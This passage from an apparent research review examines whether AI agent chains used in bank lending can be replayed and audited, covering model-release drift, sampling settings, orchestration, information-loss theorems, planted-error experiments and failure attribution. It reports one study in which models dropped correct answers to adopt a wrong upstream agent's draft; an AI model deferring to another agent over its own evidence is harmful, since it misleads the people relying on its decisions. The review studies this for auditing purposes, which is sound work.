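The two Llama models are small, with three and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Han ran them locally. The chains are also simpler than those a bank would use and give the agents fewer ways to vary. Han fixed the order of the steps and froze the tools' results, so no agent could choose its next step or look anything up.

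### A new release and missing controls

The 32 constructed cases cover credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing, with eight of each. For Study 1, Han ran every case three times on each of four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days, with unchanged instructions. The second release gave the same most frequent verdict as the first in all 32 cases. Agreement with the first release then fell to 29 of 32 cases (0.906). Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases changed verdicts in different cases, so a bank that watched only the overall agreement rate wouldn't know which past decisions to recheck.

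Three changed cases are too few for a reliable rate. Even if the 32 cases had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 2 and 25 per cent. Han also compared releases with different names, so the study doesn't show that a provider changed a model without notice while keeping its name. A bank that had set its system to use the first release could have kept using it until the provider withdrew it.

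Providers can also withdraw the settings that make replay easier. A language model chooses each next piece of text from several candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the likeliest candidate. A seed is a starting number that makes the random choices repeatable. With temperature at zero, the smaller Llama model gave the same verdict in all five repetitions of every case, both in a single call and in a chain of ten agents. When Han set neither temperature nor seed, 83.1 per cent of single calls and 74.4 per cent of chain runs gave the most common verdict for their case.

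Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature to zero, and Anthropic has never let customers set a seed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini doesn't accept a custom temperature either, according to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested repeated data analyses.

The hosted models hardly varied. Claude Haiku 4.5, with temperature at zero, departed from its usual verdict in 1 of 320 runs, and Claude Opus 5, on its default settings, in 1 of 960. The single departure by Opus 5 turned a clear credit approval into a referral because of one late payment. Han uses the two departures to show that hosted models don't repeat perfectly, not to estimate how often they vary. The results suggest that losing an old model version is a bigger risk for a bank than variation within the current one.

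### The same model in a different arrangement

In Study 2, Han kept the model and the cases fixed and changed only the orchestration. At temperature zero, a single call to the smaller Llama model and a ten-agent chain built on it each repeated their own verdicts on every run, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that switched from one to the other could change half its decisions with the same lending policy. The direction of the change depends partly on the roles the designer chose, which in Han's chain included a critic and a compliance agent.

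Only the first three agents in that chain read the case. The others receive reports, just as the risk agent in the loan chain receives the summary. Han then varied the number of agents from one to fifty and left the temperature unset. The complete record was never identical word for word across all runs of a case, though the final verdict often was.

Agreement on the verdict fell from 91.2 per cent for one agent to 75.0 per cent for five, then rose to 87.5 per cent for forty. It recovered because the longer chain gave different cases the same verdict. The eight money-laundering alerts at first received a mix of "clear" and "escalate", but the forty-agent chain escalated all eight. Han measures this with an index that is 0 when every case gets the same verdict and 1 when verdicts are spread evenly over the permitted actions. The index fell from 0.324 to 0.086. The larger Llama model showed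 a similar but statistically unclear decline. For Claude Sonnet 5, the index started at 0.749 and fell by 68 per cent in the largest chain Han tried with it.

Word-for-word identity is a strict standard, because "low balance" and "small balance" count as different. Han therefore also tried a looser rule, under which two runs match if each stage contains the same numbers and mentions the same actions. The single call to the smaller Llama model passed in 8 of 32 cases, and the longer chains passed in none. Part of that drop occurs because a longer chain has more calls that must all match. If each of eleven calls independently matched 90 per cent of the time, all eleven would match only 31 per cent of the time. Han acknowledges this, and adds that a score of zero doesn't prove that the original decision can't be reconstructed from its records.

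### A score that crosses a threshold

Study 3 tests a statistical model rather than agents. The model is a logistic regression that estimates each applicant's risk from five variables. Han used a public data set from the credit-scoring company FICO on home-equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. Han fitted one version of the model on 5,808 records and a second on 7,745, then compared them on 1,937 records used to fit neither. The rule was to approve applicants with an estimated risk below 0.45, deny those at 0.55 or above and refer the rest.

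The older version gave applicant 2270 a risk of 0.5580 and denied the application. The newer version gave 0.5488 and referred it. Each version returned the same score in all ten of its runs, but the shift of 0.0092 between them changed the outcome. The update changed 23 of the 1,937 actions, or 1.2 per cent, and in all 23 cases the older score was within 0.0161 of a threshold. The usual measure of how well a model ranks good and bad risks only fell from 0.7901 to 0.7899, so a validator who looked only at that measure would have missed the changed actions.

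The bank could have prevented this loss by keeping the old version. Han reran that version and got the same denial, then used it to test the stated reasons by changing three factors one at a time. Each change brought the score below 0.55, as expected if the stated reasons were correct. An explanation from the newer version would have described a referral, but the applicant had been denied.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in automated marking. When one model repeated its judgments five times, its verdicts changed only where its average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. The cabinet-maker's case is different because the correct ratio is far above the threshold, and only a large omission could bring it below. A bank that rechecked only borderline decisions after an update would miss this case.

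### Perfect repetition without telling applicants apart

For Study 4, Han drew 32 applications from the 1,937, none of which were among the 23 that had changed. The older statistical model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. Han gave the same applications to the two Llama models, alone and in chains, with five repetitions each.

| Model and temperature | Agents | Runs with the case's usual verdict | Usual verdicts on the 32 applications |
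|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, zero | 1 | 100% | 32 approve |
| Llama 3.2, zero | 10 | 98.1% | 15 deny, 15 refer, 2 approve |
| Llama 3.2, unset | 1 | 86.3% | 32 approve |
| Llama 3.2, unset | 10 | 61.9% | 19 deny, 13 refer |
| Llama 3.2, unset | 50 | 74.4% | 30 deny, 2 refer |
| Llama 3.1, unset | 1 | 88.8% | 31 approve, 1 refer |
| Llama 3.1, unset | 50 | 83.1% | 30 refer, 2 deny |

The system in the first row repeated every verdict and every word of its records, but it approved everyone. An auditor who measured only repeatability would have rated it perfect. The third row suggests that this small model never told the applicants apart, although Han describes it as a system that has stopped deciding. The system is also a single call, not a chain. The ten-agent chain at temperature zero was almost as repeatable and did distinguish between applicants, so on these data adding agents first increased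 the variety of verdicts, though the variety fell again in the longest chains.

Verdicts can be repeatable and varied but still wrong. A program that decided each application by the last digit of its number would give the same verdicts every time and spread them widely. Han didn't compare the verdicts with later repayment, and agreement with the older model's decisions wouldn't establish accuracy, because those are also model outputs.

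### What a chain loses and what the bank must store

Han explains the risk in chains with two theorems. The first applies a standard result of information theory, under which processing a message can't add information about its source. It assumes that only the first stage reads the case:

I(C;Y) ≤ η₂ × η₃ × … × η_N × I(C;S₁)

C is the case, S₁ is the first stage's output and Y is the final action. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Each η is between 0 and 1 and caps the share of information a later stage can pass on.

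Suppose half of all applicants have rent in a second account, and the retrieval agent reports it in four runs out of five but never reports rent that isn't there. Whether an applicant has rent is one bit of information, and the agent's summary carries about 0.61 of it. If the summary doesn't mention rent, a later agent can at best infer a one-in-six chance that the applicant has some. If the risk and decision agents each pass on at most 80 per cent of the information they receive about rent, the final decision carries at most 0.39 bits of it.

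The theorem allows a longer chain to decide as well as a shorter one, because a decision needs only part of the case and a good summary drops only the rest. Han notes that summarising alone doesn't force η below 1. In Study 2, the measured information fell from 0.299 bits for one agent to 0.085 for forty, then rose to 0.199 for fifty. The limit stops applying once a later agent can open the statements, which gives the bank a practical reason to let the risk agent open them.

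The second theorem sets a minimum for what the bank has to store:

H(B) ≥ H(T|Y)

B is the stored record, T is the part of the process that matters to the examiner, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about T once the examiner knows the decision. Suppose there are four equally likely explanations for a "decline": the firm had no rent, the agent overlooked the rent, the agent never opened the second account, or the agent counted some costs twice. The record must then hold at least two bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no answers, to distinguish them.

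Han calls the condition necessary but not sufficient, because a bank can store enough bits without storing the right ones. It could keep years of telephone recordings, satisfy the inequality and still know nothing about the rent. In the loan chain, the statements, summary and profile together contain far more than two bits and would identify the second history. The theorem is most useful as a warning that whenever a step discards something important, the bank has to store something else.

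### The weakest handoff and shared providers

Han concludes from the need for complete records that a chain crossing company boundaries can be verified no better than its worst-documented important handoff. If a data vendor deletes the statements and keeps only its summary, perfect records at the bank can't show what the vendor's agent overlooked. More handoffs also mean more chances to lose a record. If each of three handoffs has a 99 per cent chance of leaving a usable record, the chance that all three do is 97 per cent.

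Duplicate evidence weakens this claim. The bank could ask the cabinet-maker for the statements again, or use its own copy of a message the vendor has lost. Han's experiments ran within a single system, so they don't measure how often records disappear between companies.

Companies that share a provider could also simultaneously lose the ability to replay old decisions. Han found evidence of such sharing among lenders in 24,439,380 US mortgage applications filed by 4,487 lenders in six states from 2019 to 2023. Two automated underwriting systems, owned by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, evaluated between 77.7 and 90.0 per cent of the automated decisions each year. Of the 2,376 lenders that used such systems, 35.9 per cent sent more than 99 per cent of their automated decisions through one of them.

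Han cautions that the filings show only that lenders used the same systems. They don't record when the systems changed or whether lenders could still run old versions, and they document no case of several lenders failing an audit together. They also concern mortgage systems, not agents. Garvey and colleagues' figure for firms that use OpenAI's models is more direct evidence of dependence on one language-model provider, but it doesn't show a simultaneous failure either.

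### Repeatability in other financial tasks

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, also found that an agent can repeat its decision while changing the steps it takes to reach it. The study examined 2,957 runs on invented money-laundering alerts and data errors. On the data errors, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs for 84 per cent of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26 per cent. In other cases, agents used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

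Unlike Han's agents, these could choose their tools. Newer models behave similarly. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases. About 95 per cent of Terra's runs and 94 per cent of Sonnet's gave the most frequent decision for the case. Agreement fell to 51.5 per cent for Terra and 45.0 per cent for Sonnet when the comparison covered every tool call with its inputs and results. In one case, one of Sonnet's runs worded its search for earlier corrections slightly differently and found none, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. All three runs reached the same decision.

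Repeatable decisions can also be wrong. In the same work, Khatchadourian tested two automated checks that decide whether a banking assistant may act. One gave its usual verdict 98.7 per cent of the time but followed the written rule in only 54.5 per cent of answers. The other gave its usual verdict 93.1 per cent of the time and followed the rule in 82.6 per cent of answers. A bank that chose between them by repeatability would pick the check that followed the rule less often.

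Some studies report much more stable results. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a language model for each of 6,075 forecasts three times and found that about 96 per cent of the variation was between cases rather than between repetitions. *QuantEval* (2026) reran financial question-and-answer tests and found that average scores moved by less than one percentage point. Both results are compatible with Han's, because Study 3 also had stable averages and 23 decisions still changed. Small variations in a forecast are acceptable in research on thousands of firms, but they can decide a loan when the applicant is close to the threshold.

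The number of repetitions also affects these figures. If each run independently has a 90 per cent chance of giving one verdict and a 10 per cent chance of giving another, three runs all agree 73 per cent of the time and eight runs only 43 per cent. A bank comparing two suppliers' repeatability should therefore ask how many times each repeated its test.

### When records are enough

A bank cannot rerun a human underwriter's decision, because a loan officer who sees the cabinet-maker's file again may remember it, have more experience or be in a different mood. Banks have always defended such decisions with the documents, notes and rules in the file. The expectation that a decision can be rerun comes from statistical models, and it would be odd to hold agents to it merely because they are software.

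A failed replay doesn't prove that a verifiability gap exists. Under the gap's definition, the examiner's standard determines which evidence is enough, and that standard doesn't always require replay. Han's theorems also concern stored records, while the studies mostly test whether a system gives the same result when rerun.

An examiner could find the mistake in the cabinet-maker's case from the records alone, by comparing the summary with the statements without running anything. The records don't show why the retrieval agent left out the rent, but a loan officer who had overlooked it probably couldn't explain the omission either.

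Replay can help show what would have happened otherwise. The bank could correct the summary to $54,000 and run the old versions of the risk and decision agents again. If they still refuse the loan, cash flow was not the only reason, and the bank's explanation to the applicant was incomplete. The bank could also run the old retrieval agent on other refused files to see whether it tends to miss rent. Each test would again need several runs.

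For such tests, the bank needs the old tool results as well as the old model. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which tools may return new data, from a controlled replay with frozen data. If the tenant has since moved out, a live rerun could confirm the refusal for a reason that didn't exist at the time. In a controlled replay, the agent may request data that it didn't request originally and that is therefore missing from the frozen set, so the bank has to decide in advance how the test will handle such requests.

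Reconstruction fails if the records are incomplete. In another test, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The shortened records still agreed with each other, and all passed a format check. Comparing them with a second log, written as each tool finished, revealed every deletion. The same process wrote both logs, so one fault could still damage both. In the loan chain, a missing entry could make it look as if the retrieval agent had never opened the second account, and the bank might then fix the wrong problem.

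### Renewing approval after a change

Han wants banks to renew an agent's authority whenever the language model, the orchestration or the provider's controls change significantly, instead of relying on periodic reviews. In Han's account, a decision becomes harder to reproduce when something important changes and nobody has preserved its earlier state, not simply because time passes. Auditors similarly rely on an earlier test of a program only while the program stays the same.

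The revised US guidance has already moved in this direction by dropping the yearly review. The Federal Reserve and OCC also expect banks to watch for conditions that could make an immaterial model material. Han's rule has a stricter trigger but includes no test for which changes matter. Someone may edit a prompt every week, and the releases in Study 1 arrived about every two months on average, which leaves little time to validate each change fully.

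A bank could quickly separate minor changes from important ones by running the old and new versions on the same stored applications before switching, and having a loan officer examine only those where the result differs. If an update changes 1.2 per cent of decisions, as in Study 3, a random set of 59 files has about a 51 per cent chance of including at least one changed decision, and a set of 299 about 97 per cent. Adding files with ratios close to 1.25 would reveal small shifts sooner. The random files are still needed to catch large omissions, and the bank should run the old version more than once to see how much its results vary between runs.

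Reviews at fixed intervals are still useful because the bank may not notice every change a provider makes, and its applicants can change without any new release. If more small firms begin letting out part of their premises, the retrieval agent's existing weakness will affect more decisions, even if nobody has altered the chain.

### Running the model locally

A bank that runs the language model on its own computers can decide when to replace it and can keep the old version. Han recommends storing the model together with its settings, the tools' results, the messages between agents and the lending thresholds. In Study 1, the local Llama model returned its usual verdict in all 320 runs at temperature zero.

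Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, go further and recommend small models for all regulated tasks. Across their 480 runs, two models with seven and eight billion parameters always gave identical answers at temperature zero, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs. Both authors work at IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. Each result rests on 16 runs, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81 per cent. They stress that they measured repeatability, not correctness, and Han's small model, which approved everyone, shows that a model can have the first without the second.

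Running a model locally doesn't guarantee that it will repeat its decisions either. In the January study by Khatchadourian, GPT-OSS-20B ran locally with temperature at zero and a fixed seed, yet its recorded decisions changed on 14 to 16 per cent of cases over eight runs. Han built a ten-agent chain on the larger Llama model, also with temperature at zero. Two runs of the same case produced the same record only 45 per cent of the time and the same verdict 91 per cent of the time.

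One cause of different answers to identical requests is that computers process several requests together, and the number in each group can slightly change the calculations. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a Thinking Machines Lab test in which this effect led a large model to give 80 different answers in 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero. A bank can avoid the effect by processing requests one at a time, which is slower, or by using software designed to give the same result for any group size.

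If a small local model reads statements less well than a hosted one, using it would make the bank's decisions easier to reproduce but less accurate. Han's other option is to delegate less, letting the chain approve loans but sending every refusal to a loan officer with both sets of statements. With 400 refusals a year and an hour for each file, this would take one officer about ten weeks a year.

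## Experiments on errors passed between agents

Han tested whether a chain makes the same decisions when rerun, but not whether a later agent notices when a summary leaves something out. Other researchers have planted errors in one agent's output and tracked them through the chain. Banks that validate their agents one at a time need these results, because testing each agent separately leaves the error rate of the whole chain uncertain.

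### What three error rates say about a chain

Suppose the bank tests each of the three agents in the loan chain on 1,000 applications, always with correct inputs, and each makes a serious mistake in 20 of them, or 2 per cent. Suppose also that no later agent corrects an earlier mistake. If all three fail on the same 20 applications, the chain gets 20 wrong, or 2 per cent. If no two fail on the same application, it gets 60 wrong, or 6 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 per cent, so the chain's error rate is 5.9 per cent.

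The separate results don't show where in this range the chain's error rate falls. Agents that share a language model may make mistakes on the same files, which would bring the rate closer to 2 per cent. The real rate could also be above 6 per cent if the testers checked the retrieval agent only for false statements, because its 2 per cent would then exclude omissions such as the missing rent.

The error rate also depends on how often agents correct the mistakes they receive. If each later agent corrected half of them and made no new ones in those cases, the rate for independent mistakes would fall from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent. Tests on correct inputs can't measure this because they give the agent no mistakes to correct. Two risk agents could have the same validation result even if one would query a summary that mentions a second account but no income from it, and the other would accept it.

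### Correct answers abandoned after a wrong message

An agent that answers correctly by itself may answer wrongly when another agent gives it a wrong answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on questions, first with only the evidence needed to answer them, then with a draft answer from an upstream agent added. The questions came from five test sets on database queries and reading comprehension, none of them financial. The models gave 2,667 correct answers without the draft, and 297 of these (11.1 per cent) became wrong when it was added. For one combination of model and test set, the share was 32 per cent. The rate after a wrong draft is presumably higher than 11.1 per cent, since many of the drafts were correct.

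The team examined 82 of these changed answers, and in 77 the model had adopted the draft's wrong answer. Telling the model to prioritize its evidence didn't help, and neither did showing it the draft only after it had answered.

Letting the risk agent open the bank statements may therefore not be enough to fix the cabinet-maker's case, because the agent might read them and still adopt the summary's $39,600. It would be safer for the agent to calculate the cash flow without seeing the summary, and for an ordinary program to stop the application if the agent's figure differed from the summary's. Deleting the summaries could do harm, because Gong and colleagues found that removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

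### Wrong figures in a financial chain

The most informative financial experiment is in Singh and Pawar's *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). They built a chain of four agents that extracts figures from US companies' filings, calculates changes and ratios, writes a report and reviews it. They altered 346 figures across 140 questions immediately after the first agent's step, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent. Leaving out the cabinet-maker's rent is an error of similar size, as it lowers the cash flow by 27 per cent.

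In the first test, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings. It recognised 72.0 per cent of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9 per cent in the last agent's. The largest drop came at the first handoff, where plain figures turned into calculated ones. Stronger models did better at the first stage, and the best found 87.0 per cent. Models missed dollar amounts more often than percentages, because a wrong dollar amount can look plausible for a large company, as $39,600 can for a firm of nine people.

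A second test, with a chain built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared checks at different points in the chain. Without any check, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors survived into the final report. With a check at the end, 58.4 per cent survived, and with a check after every agent, 16.2 per cent did. The first of these checks alone caught 75.4 per cent of the errors, nearly as many as all of them together (76.9 per cent).

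These results overstate the benefit of early checks for two reasons. First, the checks compared the agents' numbers with reference values already known to be correct. A bank has no such values for a new application and must work them out from the statements. Second, the final check could only report errors because no later agent could correct the report, whereas a bank could stop a doubtful application at that point. The results still support checking figures against their source before another agent turns them into ratios and prose.

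In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play four roles in a loan approval, from intake officer to approval manager. They planted five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each. The final result was correct in 70 per cent of runs after a tool failed and in 40 per cent after an unclear instruction. It was never correct after a corrupted value, conflicting results from other agents or a step taken too early, and retrying didn't repair these three kinds of fault.

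The task was only a chain of sums presented in a loan setting, and one model simulated all the agents. Each step used the previous result, so a wrong value would spread unless the model detected it. In a related test, a model recovered from only 8 per cent of one set of faults, but from 67 per cent of them when it was given the correct earlier value.

### Missing information

Planting wrong numbers only partly reproduces the cabinet-maker's problem, because in that case the retrieval agent wrote nothing false. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested incomplete messages as well as lost, late and altered ones in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They introduced 15,882 faults into chains that ran on three language models. The 100 tasks covered web use, software repair and office work, but not banking. About 80 per cent of the runs with an introduced fault failed.

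A lost message usually caused a visible interruption. But when a message lost part of its content and remained readable, 76.2 per cent of the failures with complete records produced no immediate warning. In some of these runs the final answer was right and only the supporting evidence was missing, which Zhou and colleagues could count as a failure. A bank that has to explain its refusals might well do the same.

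The study also compared three arrangements of the agents. In the most successful one, the decision agent received the evidence directly from the agent that gathered it, as well as the version that passed through a verifier. This arrangement succeeded in 53.0 per cent of faulty runs, compared with about 3 per cent for the other two. Changing the arrangement turned far more failed runs into successes than changing the language model did.

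Zhou and colleagues damaged messages on their way between agents, so an intact version still existed. A second copy of the summary wouldn't help the cabinet-maker, however, because the retrieval agent never wrote down the rent. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes such omissions to the way agents write notes, recording their conclusions and dropping observations whose importance they haven't recognised. It recommends giving the original record to whoever writes the next summary or, as a second-best option, making the summary longer. More elaborate instructions to the writer can't replace either measure.

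### Predicting the chain from its parts

Separate tests become more useful if they include faulty inputs. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. They scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs, then estimated how strongly each agent passes differences on. In a simplified chain with one type of error, the prediction is:

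*final change = m₃ × m₂ × initial change*

Here *m₂* and *m₃* are the shares of a change that the second and third agents pass on. If the initial change is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two agents pass on 0.9 and 0.5 of what they receive, the predicted final change is 0.18. The full method tracks several types of error at once and allows for branching chains.

The team tested the predictions on general-knowledge questions with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. The predictions ranked situations by how strongly the system would react, and their average correlation with the observed ranking was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct statistical estimate that ignored the chain's structure reached 0.47. The predicted sizes of the reactions were less reliable than the ranking. The scores also measure changes in text, so they don't give a rate of wrong decisions.

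Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent received the planted error through a shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when just one agent received it. The loan chain is closer to the first case, because no agent after the retrieval agent has a correct version of the statements.

A language model did the scoring, which adds another source of error. If the risk agent wrote that the summary had left out the rent, a scoring model might wrongly count this as repeating the mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents this kind of miscount in a test with travel-planning agents.

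| Experiment | Models that received the errors | Tasks | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Database queries, reading | 2,667 answers that were right without a draft | 11.1% became wrong |
| Singh and Pawar | Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the test of checks | Company filings | 346 planted errors | 60.7% survived without checks |
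| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Simulated loan approval | 30 runs per fault type | 0% to 70% ended correctly |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models | Web, software, office work | 15,882 faults | 80.2% of runs failed |
| Yu and colleagues | Three Qwen models | General knowledge | Six arrangements per model | Accuracy fell 2 to 27 points |

The rates aren't comparable because each team planted different errors and defined failure differently. None of the experiments used real loan applications.

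### Finding the agent at fault

Once the bank knows that a decision was wrong, it has to work out which part of the chain to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to automate this. Its test set, Who&When, contains records of failed runs from 127 systems. People marked the agent and the step at fault in each run, and language models then tried to identify both from the records. According to Arslan (*Audit Without Verification*, 2026), the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. The models were better at finding the agent when they read the whole record at once, and better at finding the step when they read it step by step.

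*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. In the cabinet-maker's case, this is the step where the retrieval agent wrote the summary. But the bank's developers had decided before the run that the risk agent would not see the statements. That decision is not a step in the execution trace, so it cannot count as the faulty step under this definition.

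An error may also occur well before its first visible symptom. In the Who&When runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, a median of five steps separated an invented fact from its first symptom. The median was 8.5 steps when an agent had misread an observation or failed to use it properly, but that figure comes from only ten runs. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits the figures in financial analyst agents' reports, records the first stage at which a figure is visibly wrong and warns that an earlier stage may have caused the error.

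People can agree quite well on what kind of failure occurred. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used more than 1,600 traces to sort failures into 14 types. Chen and colleagues report the annotators' agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree on 94 per cent of cases.

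Annotators can agree on the type of failure without agreeing on which step was at fault, and some failures have more than one cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 26 of 95 runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows several faulty steps per run. If only one answer is allowed, a program may be marked wrong for naming a real cause that the annotators didn't choose.

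Planting the errors removes much of this doubt. Who&When Pro, a later test set described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, introduced one error into each, and kept only those that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure without asking annotators.

Finding the exact step remains difficult. *DeFA* (October 2026) applied the step-by-step method to 184 runs from the original Who&When as a baseline for its own method. With three language models, the baseline found the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of runs and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent. It came within three steps in about 60 per cent. More specialised methods may do better, but a bank shouldn't decide which agent to repair based on automatic verdicts this inaccurate.

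Success in tracing an error to its origin also depends on what the investigator reads. Arslan planted missing records and contradictory quantities in a simulated supply chain of six agents, then asked a separate language model to investigate where each fault began. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the investigator found the origin in 26.0 per cent of cases from the agents' reports and 63.9 per cent from the original documents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were nearly equal, at 63.2 and 63.3 per cent, because those agents more often flagged the right place themselves.

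When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had suggested the true origin of the error, the investigator working from their reports found it in only 4.1 per cent of cases. Deleting the line in which each agent named its suspect raised that figure to 45.2 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent when an agent had suggested the true origin. An internal auditor investigating the cabinet-maker's refusal should therefore read the statements before any agent's account of what went wrong.

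### Passing a failed test along the chain

Finding the faulty agent helps only if the bank also deals with everything that depends on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose recording these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails validation, software passes a penalty along the arrows and blocks all agents downstream, however many steps away they are. A powerful agent with sound inputs can keep running, because an agent's own importance doesn't trigger a block.

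If the retrieval agent failed a test, the bank would automatically stop the risk and decision agents, as well as any anti-money-laundering chain that used the same retrieval agent. The software would also check for new versions of the provider's model and change the agents' status when it found one, so nobody would have to remember which decisions a change affects.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the proposal only in their simulation. One failure blocked the six dependent agents and left the other ten running. The rule guarantees this result, so the simulation shows that the program follows the rule but provides no evidence that the rule would reduce wrong decisions in a bank.

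The graph can pass on only failures that someone has found, so all three agents would stay approved if nobody had tested the retrieval agent for omissions. The rule also blocks an agent whether it copies the summary or checks the original statements. Measurements like those of Yu and colleagues could help a bank tell the two kinds of agent apart.

Before any of this, the bank scores each agent's possible harm from 1 to 10. The lowest score is for an agent that only retrieves information and leads to no later action. The retrieval agent's summary does lead to later action in the chain, but a bank that scored the agent alone could miss this and give the lightest tests to the agent whose reading of documents matters most.

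### Credit-risk concepts for agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the analysis from one bank to the whole financial system. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but do not write on its behalf. They begin with the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the debt the bank would then lose and by the amount outstanding. With a 2 per cent probability of default, a 40 per cent loss and $150,000 outstanding, the expected loss is $1,200.

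One proposed way to estimate an agent's risk is to multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model version makes the retrieval agent overlook rent. If it does, 40 firms are wrongly refused before anyone notices, and each loses $10,000. The expected harm is 5 per cent of $400,000, or $20,000. This calculation at least includes the applicants' losses.

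A bank can reduce its risk by lending to many borrowers who are unlikely to all default at once. Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding agents doesn't have the same effect if they all run on one language model. Suppose ten chains each fail on 2 per cent of days. If their failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail on the same day. If every failure comes from the shared model, all ten fail together on 2 per cent of days, and splitting the work among more chains doesn't change that.

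The monograph concludes that monitoring can't remove this shared risk and that the financial system should limit its dependence on any single model in advance. It also proves that no amount of detection can replace prevention when harm is irreversible, but the proof assumes that a review can't stop an action before it takes effect. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a payment that a loan officer must approve first, or to a refused loan application that the bank can reopen. The monograph is a mathematical proposal with illustrative numbers, and it has yet to be fitted to real data.

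### What an end-to-end test would add

The bank can test the retrieval agent on real applications to measure how often it leaves out income, and plant omissions to measure how often the rest of the chain fails to catch them. It needs both figures, because planted omissions don't show how often the agent makes this error on its own. If the agent omits decisive income in 2 per cent of applications and the rest of the chain misses a quarter of those omissions, the chain will wrongly refuse about 0.5 per cent of applicants for this reason.

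To measure how often errors survive, a loan officer could prepare correct summaries of past applications, and a tester could remove from each an item of income large enough to change the decision. The bank would then run the risk and decision agents on both the altered and correct versions and count how often they refuse, correct the figure or stop. Running the correct versions would help the bank distinguish the effects of the planted errors from those of faults already present. *POIROT* (2026) planted faults in a simulated investment firm and found others it had not planted, such as company results dated after the simulated trading date.

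In the current loan chain, nearly all of the planted omissions would probably go undetected, because the later agents have nothing to compare the summary with. The bank would learn that even a perfect validation result for those two agents gives no protection against missing income.

The bank can add the program that compares deposit totals and repeat the test, starting from the statements. The tester now plants the error in the retrieval agent's output after the agent has read the statements, so the program can compare the altered output with the original statements. In other cases, the tester could label rent as a transfer or report an owner's savings as sales. If a loan officer signs off decisions, the bank can include altered copies of old files among the cases for review and measure how many the officer catches. The bank can calculate how many cases it needs the way an auditor calculates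 the size of a random sample.

Testers can plant only the errors they think of, and in 2012 few people would have thought to check whether JPMorgan's spreadsheet used a sum where it needed an average. A bank should therefore add to its test cases every new type of mistake that its loan officers find in real applications.

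## Validating an agent by parts, and agents as validators

A bank can use planted errors to measure how often its chain fails, but a failed test doesn't show whether an agent misread the file or read it correctly and then decided badly. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes testing each part of an agent's decision separately: the information it receives, the beliefs it forms, the forecasts it bases on them, the action it takes, and how well the result serves the user's objective (its utility). Testing every part takes a lot of work, and banks could give some of it to other AI agents. Those agents are useful as validators only if they don't make the same mistakes as the agents they check.

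### Deciding without seeing the true state

Dixon's framework uses the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model from control theory. The agent has to act in a world whose state changes over time and can't be seen directly. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it as it sees signs of the actual state.

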